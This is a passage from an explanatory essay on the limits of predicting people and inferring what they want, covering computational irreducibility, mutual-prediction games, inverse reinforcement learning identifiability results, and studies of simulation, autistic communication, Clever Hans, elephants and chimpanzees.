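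Lloyd sometimes claims more than he proves. He writes that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them, but his proof covers only some decisions. His own choice of lunch is a counterexample. For years he and his wife ate at Josie's in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

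In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a different objection, that the theorem doesn't prevent Alice from predicting Bob if she has slightly more computing power than he does. A program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. For n = 1,000,000, that is about 0.14 percent more steps, ignoring constant factors. The theorem is therefore mainly a problem for someone trying to predict their own decisions, not for a much faster alien.

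Aaronson thinks it matters little that Bob could defy a prediction if Alice told him about it, because she could seal it in an envelope for him to open afterwards. In his view, the serious obstacle is getting the information she needs, which is Bob's program and what it is working on. Nobody knows whether the laws of physics allow anyone to scan a living brain in enough detail without destroying it.

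Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility leads to a similar conclusion. In *A New Kind of Science*, he calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting it takes almost as many steps as the system itself goes through. His examples are cellular automata, grids of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. Some rules produce a simple repeating pattern, so anyone can work out the thousandth row without drawing the 999 before it. Another rule of the same type produces a pattern that seems to have no such shortcut.

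It is unclear whether brains are like this. Wolfram strongly suspects that their overall behaviour is irreducible, but he doesn't prove it. Even if he is right about the details, a forecaster may not need them. Someone who can't tell which cells will be black in the thousandth row might still know that about half of them will be. Similarly, a forecaster might easily predict that the bookkeeper won't take a job at $5 an hour, even if predicting the firing of each of her neurons would require simulating them all.

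If a decision had no shortcut, speed would matter more, because the predictor would have to go through every step and could finish first only by taking the steps faster than the person does. This irreducibility is therefore a much bigger problem for a slow predictor with a clever theory than for a fast one with a complete model.

Aaronson thinks one kind of prediction would require something close to a copy of the person. In Newcomb's problem, before you choose, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects you to also take a second box containing $1,000. You could base your choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters, so to predict you reliably, the predictor would have to know that name and any other fact you might use. This is a good argument about predictors that never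 fail, but few people would choose by counting letters, so a predictor could have an excellent record without knowing such facts.

### When the target is predicting you

Unlimited thinking also fails in some contests between minds trying to predict each other. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) uses a game in which two players each turn a penny to heads or tails. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they don't. The winner gets a snack that depends on which sides are showing. For example, A gets an ice cream cone for two heads and a milk shake for two tails. Neither player knows how much the other likes each snack.

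Suppose B has been alternating between heads and tails. A expects tails next and plays tails to match. If B is also good at predicting, B predicts this and plays heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. If either player is sure what the other will do, at least one of them is mistaken.

They could both make good forecasts if they chose at random and knew each other's odds. But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same to them. If B thinks there is a 12.7 percent chance that A will play heads, B's tastes for the four snacks must make B's two options equally good at exactly that figure. Those tastes could take any value within a range, so the probability of this is zero.

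This difficulty comes from not knowing what the other player values. When the prize is always a dollar and the players care only about money, each can work out that the other will play heads half the time, though neither can predict individual moves.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* proves that if two players are perfectly rational and neither can see small random differences in the other's payoffs, then with probability one at least one player's forecasting errors never fade away. The proof covers players who plan ahead, and any method of learning from the other player's moves, however much computation it takes. According to the abstract, forecasts are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time, though that fraction could be large or small.

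An alien that only watches people doesn't have this problem, because they can't react to its forecasts. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may find regularities in a game whose players can't predict each other. For example, if each player assumes that the other will stick to past frequencies and chooses the best response, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails settle down in games of this kind. But if the alien negotiates with the bookkeeper about her salary, she can learn from its offers, and may ask for more once she notices that it always gives in on Thursdays.

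She is also much easier to predict than a perfectly rational player. Aaronson once wrote a program that asked people to press G or H in any order they liked and tried to guess the next key. It checked which key had usually followed the last few presses, which took very little computing power, and it was regularly right about 70 percent of the time. This is an informal report, but the made-up coin flips that Fudenberg and colleagues analysed were almost unpredictable by comparison. The program probably did better because it could learn one person's habits from a long series of presses.

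### Saving effort by sharing a world

People have less computing power to spare for predicting each other than a fast alien would. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, worked out the best way to make predictions under such a limit. In their model, someone puts an item into one of three boxes. An actor, who wants the item, sees this 20 percent of the time. The item then has a 5 percent chance of moving to a randomly chosen box, which may be the same one, without the actor seeing. An observer always knows where the item is and has to predict which box the actor will open.

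The observer can take in only a limited amount of information about what the actor saw and where the item started. For each limit, the researchers calculated which information is most useful to keep. They compared observers with capacities of 0, 0.5 and 1.

The middle observer tracks whether the actor knows where the item is. If the actor knows, the observer predicts the box that contains the item. Otherwise it treats every box as about equally likely. It doesn't represent what the actor believes, so it can't predict that an actor with a false belief will open the box where the item used to be. This has little effect on its overall accuracy, because the actor sees the item go into a box and then misses a later move in only one round in a hundred.

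The highest-capacity observer handles false beliefs correctly. But when the item rarely moves, the observer tends to represent the content of the actor's belief only if that belief is false, or true by luck. Otherwise it tracks what the actor knows, because that gives the same prediction with less effort.

More capacity didn't improve every forecast. When the item leaves its box and then returns to it, the actor will look in the right place. The middle observer detects the move, treats the actor as no longer knowing where the item is, and spreads its guesses across all three boxes. The observer with no capacity does better here because it always leans towards the box that contains the item. It does so because actors who make no slips open that box about 46 percent of the time overall.

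Tracking what someone else knows takes little effort because the observer already knows where the item is and can reuse that information. When the researchers made observers spend extra effort tracking the item only for prediction, the strategy disappeared. They suggest that people save effort in the same way with concepts. For example, Alice would assume that Bob's idea of an apple is the same as hers instead of building a separate model of it.

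As with mental simulation, the shortcut would save less effort for an alien with different senses and concepts. The alien would have to explicitly represent much more of what people believe, and extra computing power could help with that. But the observers in the model already know how often the item moves and how an actor's beliefs lead to a choice of box. Computing power wouldn't give an alien this kind of knowledge, which it would have to learn by watching people.

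The alien might also overestimate how much people think. The preprint *Belief Neglect* argues that people don't consistently reason about each other's beliefs, perhaps because doing so takes a lot of computation. Suppose the employer wrongly believes that the bookkeeper has a second offer. An alien that easily keeps track of beliefs may expect her to notice this and ask for $26. But she may be too worried about the rent to wonder what the employer believes, and take the $24.

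## Inferring what people want from what they do

If the bookkeeper takes the $24 job, an alien may not know why. She may value a steady income, or she may have underrated her chances of a better offer. Knowing what she wants would help the alien predict decisions it has never seen her make. But the alien sees only people's choices, which depend on both what they want and how well they pursue it.

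### Working backwards from choices

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which gives a number to each thing that can happen, and learns the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Part of the appeal, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is that a reward function compactly summarises an agent's preferences and stays useful when the agent's situation changes a little.

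Ng and Russell describe the agent's world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. They assume the policy they observe is the best one for the agent's reward, and ask which rewards would make that true.

Too many different rewards can explain the same behaviour for the behaviour alone to show which is right. Someone who always picks tea over coffee might value tea at 2 and coffee at 1, or tea at 200 and coffee at 1. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because then no other choice would have been better. Ng and Russell narrow the options by preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. They also favour rewards that are zero in all but a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These rules give an engineer a usable answer, but a person's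 values may not fit them.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. An agent that always acts optimally reveals only which actions are best in each state. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more. In a common model called Boltzmann rationality, expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

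P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. If β is 1, someone who picks tea 80 percent of the time values it about 1.39 more than coffee, because exp(1.39) is about 4 and they pick tea four times as often as coffee. A perfect chooser would pick tea every time whether the difference was 1.39 or 0.01. But the calculation works only if the observer knows β and the mistakes follow the formula. Skalse and colleagues accept that people rarely fit it exactly.

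### What an ambiguous reward can still predict

An alien can often predict choices correctly despite this ambiguity. Suppose the bookkeeper refuses every offer of $24 an hour and keeps looking. Her search has an even chance of ending in a $30 job across town or a $20 job near her home, and she takes whichever turns up. She may care only about pay, so the distant job is worth 30 to her and the nearby one 20. Or she may hate commuting so much that the distant job is worth 20 and the nearby one 30. Searching is worth an average of 25 either way, so both explanations predict that she will refuse the next $24 offer too.

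Then a large employer opens across town, and the chance that her search ends there rises to 80 percent. If she cares about pay, searching is now worth 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28, and she will again refuse $24. If she hates commuting, searching is worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22, and she will accept. As with the bookkeeper's inheritance, a longer record of past choices wouldn't help the alien choose between these forecasts.

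Skalse and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how bad the problem can be. Suppose a change alters what an action leads to. For any average reward we choose, some reward function fits all the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average reward under the new conditions. The proof relies on rewards that depend on how an action turns out, as they do with the two jobs.

Changed conditions also provide new evidence. If the alien could measure what searching was worth to her before and after the employer arrived, it would have two equations for the value of the distant job, d, and the nearby one, n:

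0.5d + 0.5n = 25
0.8d + 0.2n = 28

The only solution is d = 30 and n = 20, so she cares about pay. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a general result of this kind for agents whose choices are partly random in a known way. Watching them pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience, can resolve the ambiguity. This doesn't help with the alien's first forecast after the employer arrives, which it has to make before seeing her respond.

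### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

These results assume that the alien already knows how people turn wishes into actions. But people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. If someone eats a bar of chocolate every night and regrets it every morning, a program that treats all mistakes as random will infer that they value chocolate very highly. Some programs infer particular weaknesses, such as short-sighted planning, along with the person's preferences. It would be more convenient if the alien could learn all of people's weaknesses from their behaviour.

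Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't do this without further assumptions. They split a person into two parts. The reward, R, represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns the reward into a policy, π, and includes all the person's good reasoning, bad habits and biases:

p(R) = π

They then give the observer a huge advantage by assuming that it knows the policy perfectly. It can already predict what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing to learn by watching. It only has to work out which planner and reward produce the behaviour.

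Suppose someone can accept a job or refuse it, and accepts. At least three very different agents would do this:

| Agent | Reward for accepting | Reward for refusing | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Accepts |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Accepts |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Accepts regardless of the rewards | Accepts |

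The rational agent wants the job. The anti-rational agent wants to avoid it but always acts against its own interests. The last agent doesn't care whether it gets the job.

The theorem is that any reward is compatible with any behaviour. For any policy, there is a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is, so the behaviour stays the same whether this planner is paired with a desire for money, pain or anything else. Watching the person in new environments, which could settle whether the bookkeeper minded commuting, doesn't help here because the policy already includes what the person would do in every environment.

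The same problem affects the Bayesian method of inferring mental states. The probability of the behaviour given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all possible planners. The alien therefore has to decide how likely each planner is before it can treat behaviour as evidence about what someone wants.

The alien can still predict people despite all this, but it is hard for it to know what would be good for them. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that loses only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win big, and expect to lose because of his confidence. Her call fits both explanations, even though the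 two rewards are exact opposites in this situation.

Now suppose a friend can see that Bob's cards are weak and can signal to Alice. The friend should tell her to call if she wants money and to fold if she wants Bob to win. A friend who had correctly predicted every move she made could still give her the wrong advice. In practice, the friend could learn more by watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that inferring what people want this way already requires assuming a great deal about them.

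They use an earlier theorem to show how much damage such ignorance could do. Whatever the friend does, some possible reward makes the loss at least half the maximum. For example, if the right option is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, the maximum loss is 2, and a friend who decides by coin toss loses 1 on average.

Armstrong's *preferences as an instinctive stance* treats predicting people and finding out what they want as separate tasks. Dennett's intentional stance is for prediction, and Armstrong describes a "preference stance" for finding out what people want in order to give it to them.

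### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Many theories fit any set of measurements, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether an observer could choose among combinations of planner and reward in the same way. They measure the simplicity of a combination by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If a planner and a reward match a person's behaviour, running the planner on the reward reproduces that behaviour, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Suppose the shortest program for the bookkeeper's behaviour is a million bits long. The first pair, in which she has no preferences, needs this program plus a short instruction to ignore the reward. The second gives her a reward of 1 for doing whatever the program prescribes and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the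 highest reward available. It also needs only the program and a short instruction. The third changes the reward of 1 to −1 and has the planner pick the lowest reward instead. All three pairs are nearly as simple as possible, and none of them reveals anything about what she wants.

Reversing both signs in the correct pair also leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. If the bookkeeper wants the job and reasons fairly well, an imaginary woman who dreads the job and gets everything backwards would behave identically. Describing her takes only two extra minus signs, so the two descriptions are about equally simple.

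Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct pair is much more complicated than the three useless ones, because it has to specify how far people fall short of their own goals in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate planner has to get right both the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and hearing an argument changes some people's minds about which answer to a puzzle is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the correct pair contains a lot of information that isn't in the behaviour.

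This step is a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. The correct pair of wishes and planner could be very complicated and still be the simplest way to produce the behaviour. If the bookkeeper's brain feeds a set of wishes into a planner, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain both. The useless pairs would then contain them too, plus an extra instruction. Even a short instruction could matter, because simplicity rules of this kind typically halve the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. Ten extra bits would make the correct pair about 1,000 times as likely as a useless one.

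This objection works only if the brain keeps wishes and reasoning fairly separate, and we have no particular reason to expect that it does. The choice of programming language also affects which program is shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest program, and nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language. They also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this doesn't rule out the agent with no preferences, which takes about as long to run as the behaviour itself. Behaviour alone certainly can't identify a reward, and it is plausible but unproven that adding a preference for simplicity wouldn't be enough either.

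A reader of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* suggested adding a few obvious constraints. That morning, the reader had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, but could have stabbed themselves with it instead. The anti-rational explanation implies that the reader wanted to be stabbed, which seems a good enough reason to reject it. Armstrong agrees that a single fact like this can eliminate any particular reward. But he thinks so many wrong rewards are simpler than the right one that eliminating them all would amount to building the right one by hand. The reader replied that each example eliminates many rewards at once.

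The reader may be right that a modest number of examples would help a lot. But the sandwich is evidence against the anti-rational explanation only for someone who already believes that people don't want to be stabbed. Constraints can also lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose the alien assumes that people do better than chance at getting what they want. If people are unknowingly making a disaster more likely, the alien will conclude that they want the disaster.

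### An alien that trusts emotional speech

Armstrong has also imagined how an alien might get people's wishes wrong. His alien, aAlice, notices that what people say depends on whether they are in public or in private, and whether they are emotional or calm. Members of her species mean what they say in public under strong emotion, so she assumes that humans do too and treats their calm private remarks as a social convention.

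She finds plenty of support for this. People sometimes write calmly about how authentic strong emotions are, which she takes as a rare moment of honesty. They praise their bosses in public, mock them in private, and go out of their way to please them. Their behaviour matches the praise, so she concludes the praise is sincere and the mockery is probably a way to bond with colleagues. When someone points out that people's public statements contradict each other, she says humans are fascinating and that she is working on several theories.

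Correcting her is difficult. If someone explains her mistake calmly and in private, she discounts the explanation for that reason. She may even agree out of politeness, and it could be a long time before anyone realises she hasn't changed her mind. People could try telling her publicly and with great emotion, but others would publicly contradict them, and a speech planned in private would sound odd. She would notice this and decide that emotional speeches are insincere when they are planned calmly beforehand. This is true, but it makes her less likely to listen to the people trying to correct her.

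For a while, Alice might predict people very well. She would expect office workers to keep praising their boss, and they would. Her mistake would show when conditions changed. If the boss lost his job, she might expect his staff to visit him out of loyalty, when most of them would never call him again.

Armstrong distinguishes a strong claim from a weak one. The strong claim is that an alien could never learn how another species' minds work, even with infinite time and perfect rationality. The weak claim is that a clever, motivated alien with plenty of data couldn't learn this in a reasonable time. He adds that missing a few unimportant details wouldn't matter, and that an alien that can only watch people is in a different position from one they can talk to.

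The theorem supports the strong claim about preferences if the alien makes no assumptions about how people think. It doesn't support a strong claim about prediction, because it assumes an observer that already predicts people perfectly. The story makes the weak claim easier to imagine, but it can't show how likely such a mistake is. aAlice is also more confident than her evidence justifies. A more careful alien would keep both interpretations and look for cases where they lead to different forecasts, such as what happens when a boss is fired. Armstrong isn't sure whether the problem is solvable. He thinks a few key assumptions followed by a lot of observation might be enough, but that the alien might need stronger assumptions than anyone expects.

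### Trading, checking facts and supplying labels

An alien could trade with people or watch how they spend scarce resources, ignoring what they say, much as biologists study what animals do to get food. If it offered the bookkeeper various combinations of pay and hours, it would soon learn which ones she accepts. That would help it a great deal in predicting her response to the next offer.

An alien that watched what people do could still misjudge what they want. It might see thousands of ways to make money that people don't use, and conclude that they don't want to be rich. It could test this by pointing one out. If people took the opportunity, they probably hadn't noticed it before. If they didn't, they might not care about money, might be unable to carry out the plan, or might not trust the alien. Further tests would narrow the possibilities only if the alien made assumptions about what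 people notice and how well they plan.

Another suggestion is to check what people say against what happens. Suppose a manager tells his staff at a party that the company is doing brilliantly, but tells his wife that it will close in March, and it does. After enough cases like this, Alice should see that private remarks are more accurate when people have a reason to lie in public. This is probably the best reply to the story, because it gives her evidence that doesn't depend on whom she already trusts.

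But it directly tests only statements of fact. If the manager also tells his wife that he would rather spend time with his children, no event in March will show whether he meant it. He may keep working late because he was lying, because he needs the money or because he can't say no. Alice would have to assume that people who are honest in private about facts are also honest in private about their wishes. That is reasonable, but it goes beyond what she has observed.

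People could also give the alien labelled examples, such as "this woman is happy" or "this man failed to get what he wanted". Armstrong accepts that this could work, because the labels provide the missing assumptions. It isn't clear how many labels the alien would need. The alien would also have to believe them, and might not if the person supplying them was calm. A machine, by contrast, could be programmed to accept them.

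Armstrong has suggested extracting the assumptions people already use to interpret each other. One objection, raised in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, is that these assumptions are just as hard to identify as people's preferences. Attempts to learn the planner itself have also been difficult. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an experiment that learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical problems.

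People have to make such assumptions too, because the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Yet Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, and conclude that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. The principle of charity in radical interpretation is one attempt to state such an assumption, although it wasn't meant to list people's particular weaknesses.

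### Why a complete brain model isn't enough

The most ambitious reply is that the alien could simulate the bookkeeper's entire brain. If it had a perfect model of every particle, it would seem to have all the information there is about her, including what she wants.

Armstrong thinks it would still need an added assumption. In his view, preferences are an interpretation of a system, not a fact about it. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* illustrates this with a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips the switch again, and so on until it shuts down. The same program fits at least three accounts of what the agent wants. It may want to press the first button, and the switch forces it to do something else. It may want to press the second, and the switch lets it. Or it may always do what it wants,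 and the switch changes what it wants.

The idea that the agent wants whichever button is better for its survival and reproduction is another assumption, and a poor one for people, who often use contraception.

Looking inside the agent can still help. In the poker example, Alice might run a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, or one that estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Someone reading the first program would think she wanted money, while the second would suggest she wanted Bob to win. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the parts of the program represent what their names suggest. Neurons have no such labels, so someone would have to work out which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob.

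Armstrong argues that even with a perfect copy of the bookkeeper's brain, the alien would need to know which part to consult and how to interpret it. He is answering the objection that she knows what she wants, so the copy must contain that knowledge too. He accepts that access to the brain would make the task easier, because someone could point out which areas are involved in pleasure or memory, and the alien would probably need fewer labels than it would from her behaviour alone.

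This answer is convincing about what the alien can deduce, but less so about whether preferences are facts. Someone who thinks that wanting a job is a particular brain state can say that the alien has the fact but doesn't recognise it. On either view, the alien could run the model, see that she will take the $24, and still not know whether she would thank it for finding her a $30 job across town.

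## Experiments with people who think differently and with animals

An alien would differ from the bookkeeper in so many ways that a wrong forecast would be hard to trace to any one of them. Experiments can start with much smaller differences, such as the one between a cautious person and someone who enjoys gambling.

### Predicting someone who takes more risks

If people predict others by mental simulation, anything that biases their own decisions should also bias their predictions. Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth (2026) tested this in three online experiments in *Deciding to simulate*. Participants chose repeatedly between a small number of points for certain and a gamble that might yield more. For the first hundred or so choices, one group saw mostly attractive gambles and the other saw mostly poor ones. Both groups then faced the same middling gambles. People judge an option partly by what they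 have seen recently, so these gambles should look better to the group that had seen poor ones.

In a control experiment, 266 people kept choosing for themselves, while another 266 chose as they would expect an "average, typical person" to choose. In the last experiment, 199 people chose as they would expect two invented characters to choose. One was a risk-taker who would bet a day's income on a sporting event, often speeds, and puts 5 percent of each year's income into volatile stocks. The other was a cautious person who avoids such bets, keeps to the speed limit, and puts the same share of income into a savings account.

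The bias also appeared in forecasts about the average person and the cautious character. People who had seen poor gambles predicted more gambling than people who had seen attractive ones. The groups did not differ significantly in their forecasts about the risk-taker. The correlations between people's own willingness to gamble and their later choices or forecasts followed a similar pattern, as the table shows (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

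| Whose choices came next | Group that saw attractive gambles | Group that saw poor gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Their own | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Average person | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Cautious character | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Risk-taker | 0.09 | 0.01 |

*New publication in iScience*, Turhan's (2026) summary for the University of Hamburg, suggests that people may use their own decision style to predict only those who aren't too different from them. This explanation doesn't quite fit, because the cautious character was meant to be as extreme as the risk-taker. The participants were fairly cautious themselves, but Stuchlý and colleagues found that similarity alone couldn't explain the result. They suggest that the risk-taker may have been harder to imagine or relate to, but this is a guess, since they didn't ask participants how they saw the characters.

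Oddly, the bias was weaker when people chose for themselves. The difference between the groups in the control experiment fell just short of statistical significance and faded as people made more choices. One explanation, based on a model fitted to the choices and response times, is that poor gambles made later ones look better but also got people into the habit of taking the sure thing, so the two effects partly cancelled out. The habit was weaker when people made forecasts for others.

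The results support simulation but don't rule out that people used a theory. Someone might rely on the general rule that ordinary people take good gambles, and still make a biased forecast because a middling gamble looks good after a hundred poor ones. The characters were invented, so no forecast about them could be right or wrong. The experiments therefore don't measure how accurate people's forecasts are, or whether people were right to infer someone's gambling from their driving.

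In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024), observers learned how other people liked to share money and then predicted their choices in new situations. Because the targets were real people, the observers' accuracy could be measured, and they predicted well. They also took longer to predict decisions that the other person had found hard, even when their own preferences would have made the decision easy. This suggests that they put the other person's preferences into their own decision process, which is evidence that they were modeling a mind. Their predictions carried over to new choices, but only ones of the same general kind. A difference in values may be fairly easy to correct for when predictor and target share a way of deciding.

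### Autistic and non-autistic people

Autistic and non-autistic people differ more, and often communicate differently. Psychologists have long attributed autistic people's social difficulties to a weakness in theory of mind. In *On the ontological status of autism*, Milton (2012) argued instead that when two people with very different outlooks meet, each has trouble understanding the other, which he called the double empathy problem. Non-autistic people are often badly wrong about what autistic people think, but they rarely notice because most people they meet are like them.

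Milton, who is autistic, made this argument on conceptual grounds and presented no data. If he is right, autistic people should understand one another about as well as non-autistic people understand one another, and mixed pairs should do worse.

An early test seemed to confirm this. Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, arranged 72 people in nine chains of eight, as in the game of Telephone. A researcher told the first person a surreal story about a bear, that person told the second, and so on. Of the story's 30 details, people recalled an average of 12.4 in the non-autistic chains, 13.0 in the autistic chains, and 8.9 in the chains that alternated between autistic and non-autistic people.

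The evidence was weaker than these averages suggest. There were only three mixed chains, and a detail that one person leaves out is lost to everyone after them. The paper describes the mixed chains as losing details faster, but in its fitted regression they lost them more slowly than the non-autistic chains, going from about 5.5 details behind at the first retelling to 1.5 behind at the eighth. Much of the gap therefore began with the first person in each mixed chain. All three were non-autistic and knew they were in a mixed chain. Crompton and colleagues suggest they may have been anxious or simplified the story for an autistic listener. When the researchers scored each person against the first person in the chain to allow for the poor start, the mixed chains still did worse, at 52 percent compared with 59 and 64 percent for the other two types of chain.

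The larger follow-up, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025), didn't find the effect. It tested 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, and a journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. Each chain, now of up to six people, passed on a fictional story and a factual passage. Mixed chains did not do significantly worse with either. The story results were about 8 times as probable under a model that ignored the type of chain as under one that included it, and the factual results were about 125 times as probable. The only unexpected difference was that autistic chains lost details of the story slightly faster than non-autistic chains.

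Crompton and colleagues think the more varied sample may have hidden the effect, because people in the same chain could also differ in age, gender or ethnicity. The participants were also younger than those in the original study, and the autistic participants may have worked harder to hide their autistic traits. Both explanations are possible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. The simpler explanation is that the effect in the first study was partly due to chance.

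In *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025) had people show each other how to twist a puzzle into the shape of a dog, and also found no loss in mixed chains. This probably isn't independent evidence, because the two studies used the same three sites over much the same period, and both had 154 autistic participants with an average age of 28.68.

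Retelling a story is also a poor test of prediction. It depends heavily on memory, and a speaker can do it fairly well with little idea of what the listener is thinking. In other experiments, people interpret each other directly. In one by Edey and colleagues, people moved two triangles to depict interactions, such as one triangle surprising the other, and then tried to identify what others had depicted. Non-autistic people did worse with animations by autistic people, who tended to use jerkier movements. Autistic people did no better with other autistic people's animations than with non-autistic people's, so the results matched only half of what the double empathy problem would predict.

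In *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with 49 adults in Britain and 48 in Japan. The British non-autistic participants again had more trouble with animations by autistic people, but the Japanese participants did not. The differences also appeared when the triangles depicted simple actions that involved no mental states. People may therefore have been struggling to read unfamiliar movements, which may have little to do with understanding minds.

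In *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024), 81 people from the general population watched videos of others describing emotional events and continuously rated how strongly the speaker felt. For happy stories, their ratings correlated with the speaker's own at an average of 0.87 when the speaker was non-autistic and 0.78 when the speaker was autistic. For sad stories, the averages were 0.91 and 0.86. The ratings for anger, fear and neutral stories did not differ significantly in accuracy between the two groups of speakers. The videos featured only two autistic and two non-autistic speakers, so one person who was unusually hard to read could have produced the whole difference.

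These studies suggest that people sometimes find it harder to interpret someone whose mind works differently, but the added difficulty is often small and depends on the task. None tested whether people could predict each other's decisions. Milton also thinks that many autistic people, because they have to get by in non-autistic society, understand it better than non-autistic people understand them. If he is right, practice can make up for some of the difference between minds, and an alien that had to live among people might eventually predict them better than its first attempts would suggest.

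### A horse and a herd of elephants

Animals can learn to predict people well through practice, with very little understanding. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse named Clever Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, read and tell the time, tapping his hoof to answer. A committee of experts found no trickery, and Hans often answered correctly when von Osten wasn't there.

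The psychologist Oskar Pfungst solved the puzzle and described his tests in *Clever Hans* (1907, English translation 1911). In one set, someone held up a card and Hans had to tap out the number on it. Hans was right 98 percent of the time when the questioner had seen the number, but only 8 percent of the time when the questioner hadn't. He also failed on most questions when he wore blinkers that kept him from seeing the questioner.

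Pfungst found that people unknowingly leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which started the tapping, and raised their heads very slightly when Hans reached the right number. After learning to make these movements on purpose, Pfungst could get Hans to give any answer he liked. He then took the horse's part himself, tapping with his hand while people thought of a number, and found that nearly all of them made the same movement.

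Hans accurately predicted which tap would please the questioner and earn him food. His behavioural model linked a head movement to a reward, and he needed no idea of what the questioner knew or wanted. The model worked with new people and with questions on any subject, which is why Hans fooled so many observers, but it failed as soon as the cue was missing. An alien with an excellent record of predicting people might be relying on a similar cue without anyone realising.

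Elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park use people's voices to predict who is dangerous. Maasai men sometimes spear elephants, usually in conflicts over grazing or water, while Kamba men, who are mostly farmers, pose less of a threat there. In *Elephants can determine ethnicity, gender, and age from acoustic cues in human voices* (2014), McComb, Shannon and colleagues played recordings of people saying in their own language that a group of elephants was coming. Elephant families were more likely to bunch together and sniff the air when they heard Maasai men than when they heard Kamba men. They also reacted less to Maasai women and boys than to Maasai men.

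The elephants applied what they had learned to recorded voices with no one in sight, so they weren't just reacting to particular people they had met. But the experiment gives no reason to think they knew why Maasai men attack. A behavioural model that links certain kinds of voice with danger would be enough to explain their response. Such a model would presumably lead them to flee from a Maasai man who wanted to protect them and ignore a Kamba man who had come to poach.

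### Do apes understand what people know?

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the animals most likely to predict people by attributing mental states to them. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli has long doubted that they do. In experiments he and Timothy Eddy published in 1996, young chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two people. They preferred someone facing them to someone with her back turned, but they begged from a person with a bucket over her head about as often as from one who could see them. They seemed to have learned to beg from people who faced them without understanding that the person had to see them.

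Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk raised a more general objection in *Chimpanzee minds: suspiciously human?* (2003). Suppose a chimpanzee leaves a banana alone because a stronger rival is looking at it. The chimpanzee may think the rival sees the banana and will therefore fight for it, or it may have learned that rivals fight for food they are facing. Both approaches require it to notice which way the rival is facing, and both lead to the same prediction. An experiment that changes what the rival can see usually also changes something the chimpanzee can see, so a success can't show which approach the chimpanzee used.

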